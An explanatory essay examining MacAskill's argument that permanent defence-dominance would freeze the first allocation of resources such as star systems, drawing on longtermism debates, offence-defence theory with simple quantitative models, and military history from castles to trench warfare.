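# Lasting defence-dominance and whether it would fix the first distribution of resources

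## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Defence-dominance, a term from international relations theory, is a condition in which territory, resources or power are much harder to take than to keep. In a few paragraphs of *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would follow if this condition never ended. He argues that whoever held resources when conquest stopped working could go on holding them, so an early division of resources, perhaps an accidental one, would shape the rest of the future. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay.

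Space settlement is the clearest case. Suppose three groups leave the solar system at about the same time. One is the first to reach six thousand star systems, another is the first to reach three thousand, and the third, which launched a few years late, gets one thousand. Each builds industry and defences around its stars. Any of them could attack a neighbour, but capturing a star would use up many times the resources it could supply, so nobody tries. Over time the groups change their laws, their languages and possibly their bodies. A billion years later, the borders are still where the first ships' arrivals set them, and the late group still has a tenth of the stars.

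### The argument in six steps

MacAskill does not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into six.

1. Defence gains a large advantage. Keeping a territory becomes so much cheaper than taking it that even a weak holder (any person, state, group or AI system that controls a share of resources) can resist a far stronger aggressor. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are like this. He adds, in a footnote to the essay as it appears in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected series, that he is not confident.

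2. The advantage lasts up to technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which civilisation has discovered essentially every possible technology, and it still holds at that point. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody found a way past them. After maturity nobody has anything left to find.

3. The advantage covers every domain through which one party can take power from another. MacAskill's own phrase is looser ("multiple domains"), but a holder whom nobody could invade and anybody could hack would not be secure, so the conclusion needs the wider reading.

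4. Somebody claims everything worth having. In MacAskill's picture the settlers of the stars come to control essentially all resources between them, which leaves a latecomer nothing to grow on.

5. Holders keep what they have. They live indefinitely or pass their holdings to heirs, and they part with them only by choice, through trade or gift.

6. The first allocation, meaning the distribution of resources at the moment when taking them by force stops working, therefore shapes every distribution that follows. A race to the stars, an auction and a principled scheme of division would each give lasting power to different people.

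The advantage in the first step concerns conquest, not destruction. MacAskill counts nuclear weapons as defence-dominant, even though they are destructive, because a country that has them can deter a much more powerful one from attacking.

If star systems are easy to defend, path-dependence "occurs by default", as Forethought puts it, even if nobody wants permanence. A committee that divided up the stars with no thought for the distant future would still do much to decide who held power then. Several other mechanisms in the essay depend on someone trying to control the future, such as a government that sets an AI to enforce its constitution for ever, or a zealot who edits his own mind so that no evidence can shake his faith.

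### The objection that effects wash out

MacAskill needs a mechanism of this kind because of an objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The objection is that those effects wash out. An action's effects have washed out by a given time if the action makes at most a negligible predictable difference to the value of any later time. People who accept this often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. They conclude that work for the long term should aim at ensuring that humanity survives rather than at improving the quality of the future.

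*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) sets out the general form of this reply. Let S be the set of all states the world could be in at a single moment, so that history is a path through S. A persistent state is a subset A of S such that, once the world enters A, the expected time it stays there is extremely long. Suppose that two persistent states differ in value, that the world has entered neither, and that someone can change the odds of its entering the better one. The effects will not fade quickly, because the states are persistent by definition. The paper's examples include extinction and permanent rule by a superintelligent AI. A fixed division of the stars has the same form, with A containing every state in which one group holds most of them and a second subset containing every state in which its competitor does.

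Greaves and MacAskill grant that some decisions wash out. They also say that the dispute is over foreseeable differences. Almost any act changes the distant future somehow, and the objection is only that nobody can tell beforehand whether the change will be for better or worse.

Schwitzgebel (2023) presses this last point in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that we are clueless about whether anything people can do now has a non-negligible, positive expected effect after a billion years. To show how easy it is to construct longtermist arguments, he builds one for nuclear war. Assume that a war has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that it otherwise frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2 per cent a century to 1.9 per cent. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. In his view, readers have no good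 way to tell whether this story has more or less merit than the ones longtermists prefer.

Schwitzgebel has another argument, about small probabilities. If a donation has one chance in a trillion of producing a trillion extra happy people, one in ten trillion of producing ten trillion, and so on, each possibility adds one expected life, and the total grows for as long as the list continues. But if the odds start at one in ten quadrillion and fall twentyfold each time the number of people grows tenfold, the whole infinite list adds up to two ten-thousandths of an expected life. The total depends on how fast the odds shrink, and Schwitzgebel expects them to shrink fast because probabilities compound over time.

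Lasting defence-dominance bears directly on the compounding. If an arrangement runs a risk of one in a million per century of coming to an end, its chance of surviving a billion years, which is ten million centuries, is only about 1 in 22,000. The sum comes out very differently if the risk itself declines. MacAskill gives the condition in a footnote in Forethought's collected edition. Write h(t) for the hazard rate, the risk of leaving a state at time t given that the state has lasted until then. The probability that it survives to time t is

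S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

and this probability stays above zero for ever if the integral over all future time is finite. For that, the risk must eventually fall faster than 1/t. Take a risk of 1 per cent in the first century that halves in each century afterwards: the arrangement has about a 98 per cent chance of never ending.

MacAskill has in mind a government that secures itself for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. The formula applies equally to a distribution of resources. War has been one of the large contributors to h(t), and the first three steps of the argument are reasons to think its contribution could fall almost to zero.

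Cluelessness is harder to answer this way, because someone convinced that a first allocation would last still has to judge which allocation would be better. MacAskill's answer comes from elsewhere in the series, where he and Fin Moorhouse argue that futures under human direction probably differ enormously in value. Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Defence-dominance is one of seven mechanisms he discusses, and he does not say how much of the fall he attributes to it.

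### Permanence without a world government

Earlier work on permanence mostly relied on a single ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to keep an institution faithful to its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Its main case is an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could watch potential rivals and stop them from building a comparable force or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. Such an institution would face no threat of foreign invasion, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. A year earlier, *What is lock-in* reports, Riedel had counted values as locked in once there was an AGI "singleton"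 (one decision-making agency at the top of the world order) whose values did not change.

In MacAskill's essay, outsiders can be harmless for two reasons. A hegemon, a power stronger than all others combined, may have subdued them, or defence may be so strong that a balance of power among many holders of resources lasts forever. He considers a hegemon reasonably likely in the decades after AGI, so the argument from defence-dominance matters most if none appears. The argument also explains how a single country could make its own order permanent without ruling anyone else, since it would only need to keep its share.

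MacAskill needs defence-dominance to answer a question a reader raised in a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his short summary of the essay. The reader wondered whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would fight until one had wiped out another, so that natural selection would go on shaping the future much as it has shaped life on Earth. MacAskill could reply that under complete defence-dominance, no institution could wipe out another.

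Finnveden and colleagues had briefly mentioned such a world, where many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination eventually becomes permanently infeasible. They counted this as lock-in even though no single power is in charge.

### Path-dependence, lock-in and maturity

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. According to Page's *Path Dependence* (2006), the concept began as the idea that a small initial advantage or a few random shocks could alter the course of history. MacAskill is interested in effects that meet three conditions: they might easily not have happened, they can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they change how good one should expect the distant future to be. The case of the three groups meets the first two, since the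 late launch might have been early and its consequences last a billion years. It meets the third if the groups would use their stars in different ways.

Lock-in is a stronger notion, and writers define it differently. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord says that key aspects of a civilisation's future are locked in when they are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues found this awkward because it depends on whose abilities count. Beings designed to dislike a certain change may be able to make it but never will. They therefore define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities that have more than a trivial probability. Much can still change after lock-in in this sense. In MacAskill's example, the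 United States and China compete to become the global hegemon. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the result of the contest could still make a predictable difference to everything afterwards. He concludes that lock-in is simply a large amount of path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

The definition applies to one feature at a time, so ownership of the stars may be settled even though the owners' beliefs could still change greatly. In a footnote in Forethought's collected edition, MacAskill says he is not claiming that ownership frozen by defence would amount to lock-in, since ideas can spread through such a society without any shift in power or property. He also regards the persistence of values as much more important than the survival of a particular regime.

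Technological maturity is less demanding here than it sounds. Finnveden and colleagues, who take the concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, point out that only inventions that could cause large shifts of power matter for stability. A civilisation could therefore count as mature even if it were still making discoveries in cookery or pure mathematics a million years after its last militarily useful one.

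### A strong claim and a weaker one

MacAskill's paragraphs contain two conclusions. The stronger is that shares never change, so the groups that began with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 star systems end with the same numbers. The weaker is that shares change as holders sell some systems and give others away, but the final distribution still depends on where they started. For example, the late group might sell half its systems and end with 500, but it would have ended with a very different number if it had launched first and claimed 6,000. The weaker claim would be false only if trade and gifts led to much the same result from any starting point, for instance because every holder eventually gave nearly everything to a common fund.

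He writes that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, the starting distribution "could, in principle" last indefinitely. He raises this only as a possibility, but he expects the first allocation to have a lasting influence. Even with trade and gifts, he writes, "there would still be very strong path-dependence".

His practical interest in space requires only the weaker claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), had already listed the allocation of newly valuable resources beyond Earth among the challenges that advanced AI would bring. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published on the same day as the essay on path-dependence, MacAskill observes that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system and proposes delaying settlement there. The delay would make sense even if half the stars later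 changed hands, as long as a better first allocation still led to a better final one.

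## How large a defensive advantage has to be

The argument in MacAskill's Forethought essay requires star systems to be "strongly defense-dominant", but he does not say how strongly. The advantage a holder needs depends on what it has to fear. A country that wants to repel its largest neighbour needs a smaller advantage than one that wants to repel all its neighbours together, and a country that only wants invasion not to be worthwhile for an attacker may need less than either. Scholars of international relations have tried for almost fifty years to define and measure this kind of advantage, mostly with land wars in mind.

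### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the offence-defence balance in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose a country fears invasion and doubles its army. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the new divisions are for defence or attack, so it doubles its own army, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (Townsend, 2020) credits the term to an earlier scholar, John Herz, who used it to explain why groups with no authority above them compete for power even when each mainly wants safety.

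Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defence or offence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defence has the advantage when protecting and holding territory is easier than advancing, destroying the other side's army and taking its land. A fortress is recognisably defensive, but a tank can be used to block an invasion or to lead one. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

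| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but states can often be safe at the same time |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; its preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

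Jervis put most of history in the category where defence has the advantage but defensive forces are hard to tell from offensive ones. Attacking is usually harder than defending, but an army that can defend can usually attack as well. Europe before 1914 came close to the category where attack has the advantage and the forces are also hard to tell apart, because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had a great advantage.

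MacAskill's world of settled stars would belong in the lower right of Jervis's table if its offensive and defensive weapons were easy to tell apart. Jervis wrote that a large enough defensive advantage would leave states with no security problems, and that losing conquest as a way of changing things "probably would tend to freeze the distribution of values". By values he meant the things states want, such as wealth and territory. His conclusion is close to the one MacAskill reached 47 years later, though Jervis was not thinking about billions of years.

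He thought aggression would be almost impossible if defence had enough of an advantage and the states were of roughly equal size. Even in a world of self-sufficient islands, where a small army and some shore defences could repel most invasions, he expected very weak states to be vulnerable and very large ones to be a threat. The size condition matters for the stars because the late group in the opening example has 1,000 star systems and a neighbour with 6,000.

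### A ratio of costs

"Easier" is too vague to settle whether the late group is safe. Jervis split the offence-defence balance into two more exact questions. First, how much must a state spend on defence to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack? Second, with the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike first or wait?

The answer to the first question determines how arms races develop. If one dollar of defence offsets three dollars of attack, a state can restore its safety with $3 billion when a neighbour buys $9 billion of new arms. If that $3 billion of arms alarms the neighbour, the neighbour needs only another $1 billion to offset it. The spending shrinks with each round, and the two sides spend about $13.5 billion in total. If they had to match each other dollar for dollar, the race would have no natural end. The answer to the second question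 determines how crises develop, because generals who expect the first blow to decide a war have a reason to strike first.

The first question matters more for whether a division of resources would last. Glaser and Kaufmann use it to define the offense-defense balance in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to capture territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has $10 billion of forces and an attacker would need $30 billion of forces to beat them, the ratio is three. The defence ratio, k, is the same ratio measured in units of resources.

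This ratio is separate from power, so a rich aggressor can conquer a poor country by outspending it, even when k is high. Townsend reports that Glaser later multiplied the two, defining a state's material position as its resources relative to its rival's, times the offence-defence balance. By this measure, a state with a fifth of its rival's resources and a defence ratio of ten is better placed than a state with equal resources and a ratio of one.

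The ratio also depends on the attacker's goal. Seizing one border province may take much less force per unit of defence than occupying the whole country. Townsend, who writes about satellites, leaves territory out of the definition. He finds that attackers have a strong advantage against a single satellite, but that defenders have a slight advantage in preserving a country's overall use of space. The defence ratio of a star system is similarly ambiguous, since an enemy might want the star's energy, the obedience of its inhabitants, or only a foothold on an outer planet.

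Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) used a broader definition of the balance, which included doctrine, social structure and diplomacy as well as weapons and geography. This definition is useful for explaining why wars break out, because an aggressor deciding whether to invade a small country will consider who might help that country. It suits MacAskill's argument less well, because alliances can collapse quickly and technological maturity would not prevent that. His argument needs a ratio that depends only on technology and distance, or a separate reason to expect the political conditions to last.

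### Whether anyone can measure it

Critics of the theory doubt that such a ratio exists independently of the armies doing the fighting. In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber reviewed cases including railways and tanks. He found that technology seldom favoured attackers or defenders in the way the theory predicts, and seldom caused leaders to go to war.

In *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001), Stephen Biddle objected that the theory neglects force employment, the doctrine and tactics armies use to fight with what they have. His later book *Military Power* (2004) examines the German offensive of March 1918. After more than three years of deadlock on the Western Front, the attackers gained about forty miles in two weeks with hardly any tanks, largely because their infantry had learned to move in small groups, use cover and go around strongpoints.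 If k was high in 1917, it is hard to say that new machines had lowered it by the following spring.

Soldiers have their own rule of thumb for k, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. In one of its several versions, which the Dupuy Institute (2009) attributes to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has long advised the American military, both sides lose the same fraction of their forces when the attacker has a three-to-one advantage in mixed terrain against prepared defences. But the Dupuy Institute's records of 672 division-level engagements between 1904 and 1991 include wins by outnumbered attackers, who ought to lose if the defence ratio is three. Attackers with at least half the defender's strength, but less than all of it, won 42 per cent of 77 cases, and two of the nine with between a quarter and a half also won.

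These figures make it hard to believe in a fixed ratio above which defenders are safe and below which they fall. They do not show that k was below one, because they compare strength rather than cost, and winning an engagement falls far short of conquering a country. Commanders also tend to attack where they expect to succeed, so the most hopeless attacks are missing from the records.

Glaser and Kaufmann had already answered an earlier form of the complaint. They propose estimating the ratio on the assumption that both sides choose good strategies for their weapons and terrain, and treating differences in skill separately. Military analysts make this kind of estimate whenever they compare two armies and work out how a campaign between them might go. The answer is fair, but it turns k into a claim about what competent armies could do, which can't simply be read off the results of battles.

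Biddle's objection is somewhat weaker if the balance is permanent. A civilisation that had discovered every useful weapon would presumably have explored tactics just as thoroughly, and a holder could look up the best way to defend a star system as easily as an attacker could look up the best way to assault it. Leaders could still misjudge the balance, however. Townsend points out that they act on the balance they perceive before a war, even if the war proves them wrong, and Van Evera thinks that people have believed offence had the advantage more often than it did. A very high k might therefore keep a holder's territory intact without preventing attacks, if its neighbours didn't believe k was that high.

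### Impossible to take, or not worth taking

MacAskill's definition in the Forethought essay treats two different conditions as one. A holding can be safe because no enemy is strong enough to take it, or because an enemy that could take it would lose more than it gained.

A territory may go unconquered because attackers can't take it or because it isn't worth holding. An impregnable mountain fortress with a gold mine inside is an example of the first, since everyone would like to have it. A poor village in the path of a great army is an example of the second. The army could easily take it, but would spend more on the garrison than it could collect in taxes.

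Nuclear weapons protect a country in the second way, by deterrence. Jervis called the nuclear stalemate a triumph of deterrence because the attacker's missiles would get through and the defender's missiles would then destroy the attacker. He thought this had the same results as a strong defence and was cheap, since in the 1970s the United States was spending less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. But deterrence works only on an enemy who minds being destroyed, while a strong defence also stops one who doesn't.

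Whoever holds a territory gets either kind of safety, even if they have only just seized it. Jervis noted that where an army can build effective defences quickly, a defensive advantage helps it keep what it seized in a first rush, as Germany kept a large part of France through most of the First World War. A very high k would therefore protect a raider who took a star system by surprise a year ago as well as it would have protected the settlers, so some of the holdings in the first allocation may be stolen.

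### Safety against everyone at once

A simple model, made up here for illustration and not taken from the literature, puts numbers on the first kind of safety. An attack succeeds when the attacker's resources exceed k times the defender's, so A > kD. Both sides commit everything they have. A holder with a share s of all resources faces outsiders who own the remaining 1 − s, and it is safe from all of them together only if

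k ≥ (1 − s)/s

| Holder | Share of resources | k needed against everyone else combined |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 6,000 of 10,000 star systems | 60% | 0.67 |
| Holder of exactly half | 50% | 1 |
| Group with 3,000 systems | 30% | 2.3 |
| Late group with 1,000 systems | 10% | 9 |
| Holder of one hundredth | 1% | 99 |
| One star system among 100 billion | 0.000000001% | about 10¹¹ |

The last row is an extreme case and perhaps irrelevant. If every other star in the galaxy were united against a single system, the galaxy would already have something very like a hegemon, and defence-dominance would matter much less. The row for the late group is more instructive. Against the largest group alone, the late group needs a ratio of only six. If k is seven, its two neighbours can conquer it together but not separately.

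They might not cooperate, however. Jervis observed that coalitions of rough equals usually defend the status quo, because the gains from conquest are uncertain and the victors expect to quarrel over them. Defenders can also form alliances. If the two smaller groups pool their defences, they hold 40 per cent of the stars and need a ratio of only 1.5 to keep out the largest.

A successful conquest can leave the conqueror weaker than a neighbour that did not fight. If each system supplies one unit of resources and the ratio is five, the largest group could overwhelm the late one by committing slightly more than 5,000 units. It would gain at most 1,000. If the war used up everything it committed, it would end with fewer than 2,000 units, while the neighbour would still have 3,000.

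The model ignores location, which could help either defenders or attackers. Attackers have to carry their forces to the target, which raises k and may take enormous resources between stars. But they can also choose where to strike. If star systems are too far apart to help one another, each has to survive on its own single unit while outsiders concentrate their forces on it. To hold out against everyone outside its group, a system in the largest group would then need a ratio of 4,000, and a system in the late group would need 9,000, so owning 6,000 systems would be only a little better than owning 1,000. Concentrating forces also exposes the attackers, because ships sent to another star cannot protect the systems they left.

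Nor do wars have sharp thresholds, as the battle records suggest. Economists and political scientists often use a contest success function instead, a formula that turns the two sides' investments into a probability of winning. One common form, adapted to include k, is

P(attack succeeds) = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + (kD)ᵐ)

where m stands for how decisive an advantage in strength is. At the old threshold, A = kD, the attacker has an even chance. Give the late group ten times the ratio it needed before, so that k is 90. If m is 1, a combined attack by everyone else still succeeds about 9 per cent of the time, and if m is 4 it succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. One attempt in 10,000 sounds safe, but an enemy that tried once a century would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within a million years.

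An attacker would have to commit everything it had to each attempt, and few would do that at such poor odds. Permanence therefore depends on both a high k, which makes each attack unlikely to succeed, and a poor return on attacking, which keeps the number of attempts down.

### Growth can overtake any fixed advantage

So far the shares have stood still. Suppose instead that the attacker's resources grow faster than the defender's by Δg a year. If they start with A₀ and D₀, the attacker becomes strong enough after

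t = ln(k·D₀/A₀)/Δg

years. With equal starts and a difference of one percentage point, a defence ratio of 3 protects the slower party for about 110 years and a ratio of 1,000 protects it for about 690. Even the ratio of 10¹¹ that would let one star hold off a galaxy lasts only about 2,500 years. The logarithm is responsible for this: exponential growth multiplies the attacker's strength over and over, while k is a multiplier that the defender gets to use once.

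A finite advantage therefore freezes shares only if relative growth also stops. If two parties start equal, a ratio of 1,000 lasts a billion years only if their growth rates stay within about seven billionths a year of each other on average. The difference can start above zero if it fades quickly enough. If it starts at one percentage point and halves every fifty years, the faster-growing party ends up slightly more than twice as rich as the slower one and never gets further ahead, so a ratio of 3 would be enough forever.

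Technological maturity and the end of settlement would both help keep any holder from outgrowing its neighbours, because it could no longer invent more productive machines or reach unclaimed stars.

An attacker can still put a larger share of its resources into weapons than the defender puts into defence. If the late group uses 1 per cent of its resources for defence and everyone else uses half of theirs for attack, the late group needs a ratio of 450, instead of the 9 it would need if both sides spent equal shares. Defence-dominance does not protect a holder that neglects its defences for long enough.

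Growth on both sides may also change k. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* examines simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, rising investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high, a pattern the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling. A simplified example shows what can produce this pattern. Suppose attackers and defenders independently find the same fraction of a program's flaws, and defenders repair the ones they find. When both find 10 per cent, attackers can exploit 9 per cent of the flaws. That share rises to 25 per cent when both find half, then falls to 9 per cent when both find 90 per cent and about 1 per cent when both find 99 per cent.

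Star systems may not follow this pattern. If they do, the holder of an old, heavily industrialised system has a much better ratio than settlers who landed last year with a few machines. The first years of settlement would then be the most dangerous, and early fighting could change the allocation of resources before it became fixed.

### When attack stops paying

The second kind of safety is usually much cheaper. Let v be the value of a holding to an attacker, in the same units as military spending, and let δ be the fraction that a war would destroy. The winner collects (1 − δ)v. If the defender has spent D, the attacker must spend at least kD to win, and attack stops paying once

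D > (1 − δ)v/k

If δ = 0.5, the holder has to spend 50 per cent of what the holding is worth when k = 1, 5 per cent when k = 10, and 0.05 per cent when k = 1,000.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a similar reason for preferring a large defensive advantage. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When the defensive advantage is large, attack is difficult and states need few arms to deter it. A ratio near one can also keep the peace, but arming may then use up much of what the peace was meant to protect.

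The two kinds of safety can require very different ratios. A holder of one per cent of all resources needs a ratio of 99, and must commit everything it owns, to withstand everyone else combined. With a ratio of 10, the others could easily defeat it, but they would end up worse off if it spent a little over 5 per cent of its wealth on defence.

The 5 per cent figure rests on generous assumptions, including that the attacker loses everything it commits. If four fifths of the attacker's forces survive and can fight again, it loses only a fifth as much, and the holder has to spend 25 per cent of the holding's value to be safe.

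The size of v depends on the attacker's patience. A star supplies energy for billions of years, so capturing one is close to gaining a permanent income. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values a permanent income at twenty times its annual amount, while someone who discounts it at a tenth of one per cent values it at a thousand times. In the example with k = 10, the defender needs defences worth one year's income to deter the impatient attacker and fifty years' income to deter the patient one. Attackers who don't expect to die may be very patient. Defenders can also be patient and save up over centuries, provided nobody attacks before they have finished.

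The attacker also has to care about profit. Glaser distinguished states that seek security from greedy ones, which want wealth, territory or prestige for reasons other than safety. As Townsend summarises his scheme, a defensive advantage all but eliminates the security dilemma if the other state is probably a security seeker, but leaves it moderately severe if the other state is probably greedy. An army that fights for a holy place, or to free people it regards as enslaved, may accept losses that the resources at stake could not justify. Against such an enemy, a small holder needs the larger ratio, which makes conquest impossible.

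Fear can have the same effect. Suppose k is five, and the late group, with 1,000 systems, is growing one percentage point a year faster than the largest group, with 6,000. The largest group can conquer the late group today, but will lose that ability in about 18 years, when the late group has grown by a fifth relative to it. The largest group would still lose far more from an invasion than it gained, but its leaders know they will soon lose the option, and they may decide that a ruinous war now is better than living beside a neighbour they can never again defeat.

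## Why past defensive advantages ended and whether future ones could last

A defence ratio that protects a holder today is worth much less if somebody can later find a way round it. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill answers that invention may come to an end. Whether that would make an advantage permanent depends on what ended the earlier ones. If new weapons ended them, an end to invention would remove the cause. But if they ended because kings found more money or soldiers became willing to march further, the same could happen again in a civilisation with nothing left to invent.

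### Castles and cannon

A castle let a small garrison delay an army for months. The attackers had to climb the walls, dig under them or wait for the defenders to starve, and they had to feed themselves meanwhile. Castle design had peaked by 1350, according to the reference article *Fortifications and Siege Craft*, and changed little for more than a century afterwards.

Borders changed a good deal. During the Hundred Years' War (1337–1453), English kings won and lost large parts of France, a country full of castles. Conquerors also used fortresses. The English built royal forts while occupying Wales in the thirteenth century, and these became nobles' castles in the fourteenth.

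Gunpowder ended the defensive advantage. According to a free textbook from Rebus Community, Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 with 18,000 men and forty siege guns. The University of Oxford's *French invasion of Italy, 1494* quotes the historian Francesco Guicciardini, who wrote that the French had lighter bronze guns that horses could pull at the army's marching pace. Charles entered Naples in February 1495 but could not hold it, and by July he was fighting his way home.

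The Italian states answered with a new kind of fortress, the trace italienne. It had low, thick walls and earth banks to absorb shot, and its bastions jutted out so that defenders could fire along the foot of the wall. *Fortress Under Fire* (Albert, 2026) describes the engineer Gabriele Tadino's part in this work at the siege of Padua and the defence of Rhodes. Padua held out in 1509, but Rhodes surrendered to the Ottomans in 1522 after about six months.

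The military historian Michael Howard, cited in Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), thought that defence had a strong advantage again by 1525. The attackers' opportunity had lasted about thirty years, long enough to change who owned Italy. Spain took Naples in 1503 and kept it for two centuries. Fighting continued after defence had recovered. *Scholarly study of war in 16th century*, a book review in The Christian Science Monitor, describes about seventy years of intermittent war after the French invasion. Rabà's *Technological Innovation and Search for Consensus* describes 1521 to 1559 as a war of attrition between the Habsburg and Valois dynasties.

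The new fortresses protected recent gains as well as old borders. In 1552 France took Metz, Toul and Verdun, in the Holy Roman Empire, and an imperial army failed to retake Metz that winter. But the fortresses were expensive. Potter (2023), in *The Artillery Revolution, Fortifications and Siege Warfare*, writes that new weapons made French frontiers far more costly to defend. Siena began new walls in the 1550s, ran short of money for soldiers, and surrendered in 1555 with the work unfinished. A high defence ratio is little use to a holder that cannot afford even the smallest effective fortress. Historians still argue over how gunpowder increased European military power between about 1450 and 1750, and Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, puts these fortresses at the centre of that debate.

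### Many wars and small conquests

By the late seventeenth century, fortresses of this type dominated European war. An army marching past one had to either expose its supply line or weaken itself by leaving troops behind to watch the fortress. Full sieges were so slow that most generals felt lucky to complete one or two a year. Armies also moved slowly because many soldiers had been forced to join, and officers could not let them forage unguarded in case they deserted.

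Fearon infers the balance between attack and defence in each period from how its wars went. Long wars with few decisive battles suggest that defence had the advantage, and short wars with large transfers of territory suggest that attack did. He uses a standard dataset on the great powers to compare the fortress era with the century after Napoleon.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 | 18 |
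| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 | 4 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths among the great powers in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

The great powers fought more often when defence was strong, the reverse of what Jervis's theory predicts. They seldom gained much from these wars. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could expect was a small frontier city, or land that would not pay the interest on what the war had cost. No great power's monarch lost the throne after a war in this period. Weaker states were less secure, and Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795.

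Fearon explains the frequency of war by the variance of its results. Strong defences made stalemate more likely, which made war safer for the rulers who started it. Suppose a cautious ruler values a share x of his region's territory at √x, so that losing everything hurts more than winning everything pleases. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal odds, its expected value is 0.5, and he would accept a quarter of the territory to avoid it. If a stalemate that leaves him with half is a third, equally likely result, the expected value rises to about 0.57, and he will fight unless he gets at least 32 per cent.

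Frequent small wars can eventually change shares a lot, even if each one changes little. Great powers fought each other about once every seven years in the fortress era. Suppose, for illustration, that each war moves half a per cent of a disputed region one way or the other at random. After 100 wars, the border has typically shifted by about 5 per cent of the region. After 10,000 wars, which would take some 70,000 years at that rate, it has shifted by about half. A division of the stars meant to last a billion years therefore needs defences that stop small conquests as well as large ones.

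The fortress era ended mostly for political reasons. The French Revolution produced a mass army of motivated soldiers, and Napoleon could let them forage for themselves and march quickly. Better roads and supply systems also helped. NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US military's National Defense University, argues more generally that social, economic and political changes together have shifted the balance between offence and defence, and that technology alone cannot.

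After Napoleon, an army that won a battle or two might capture the enemy's capital. Wars between great powers became rare, but they had larger effects. Three short wars between 1859 and 1871 did much to create a united Italy and a united Germany.

Fearon names several weaknesses in his comparison. The diplomatic settlement of 1815 may explain much of the later peace. An innovation that made both victory and defeat more complete would shorten wars without favouring attackers over defenders, but his method would wrongly count it as a gain for attack. There is better evidence that defensive strength and peace do not always occur together than that defensive strength makes peace less likely.

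### Trenches

The deadlock on the Western Front lasted less than four years, from late 1914 to 1918. Barbed wire held attackers in front of the machine guns, and when attackers did break in, railways brought up the defenders' reserves faster than men could advance on foot over broken ground. The infantry tactics that Biddle describes restored some movement in March 1918. From August the Allies advanced steadily with artillery, infantry, tanks and aircraft working together, against a German army that was exhausted and short of men.

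While the line in France hardly moved, the war destroyed several of the states fighting it. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917. Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918, the Ottoman Empire soon afterwards, and Germany lost Alsace and Lorraine. Much of this damage came from blockade, debt, hunger and revolution, which trenches could not prevent.

Fearon questions the usual view that tanks gave the advantage back to attackers, which Germany's conquest of France in six weeks in 1940 seemed to prove. Cold War analysts thought defenders had the advantage on the border between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides had thousands of tanks. If the same technology favoured defenders in the 1970s, it might have done so in the 1930s too, had every army known how to use it. On this view, Germany won because it learned faster than its enemies, so power shifted in 1940 even though the offence-defence balance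 may hardly have changed.

That reading supports MacAskill a little, because a head start of this kind should disappear once everybody has learned everything. It supports him less for the years before then, when one holder may understand a new weapon long before the others do.

### The case that the balance rarely moves

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that the overall balance between offence and defence has stayed fairly stable through several technological revolutions. His main evidence is the worldwide rate of death in war from 1400 to 2013, which varies greatly from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend. About the same share of the population died in war in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft.

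Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. A country that invades another has to hold what it captures, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack or defence easier may not change the balance of power much, because everyone has to do both.

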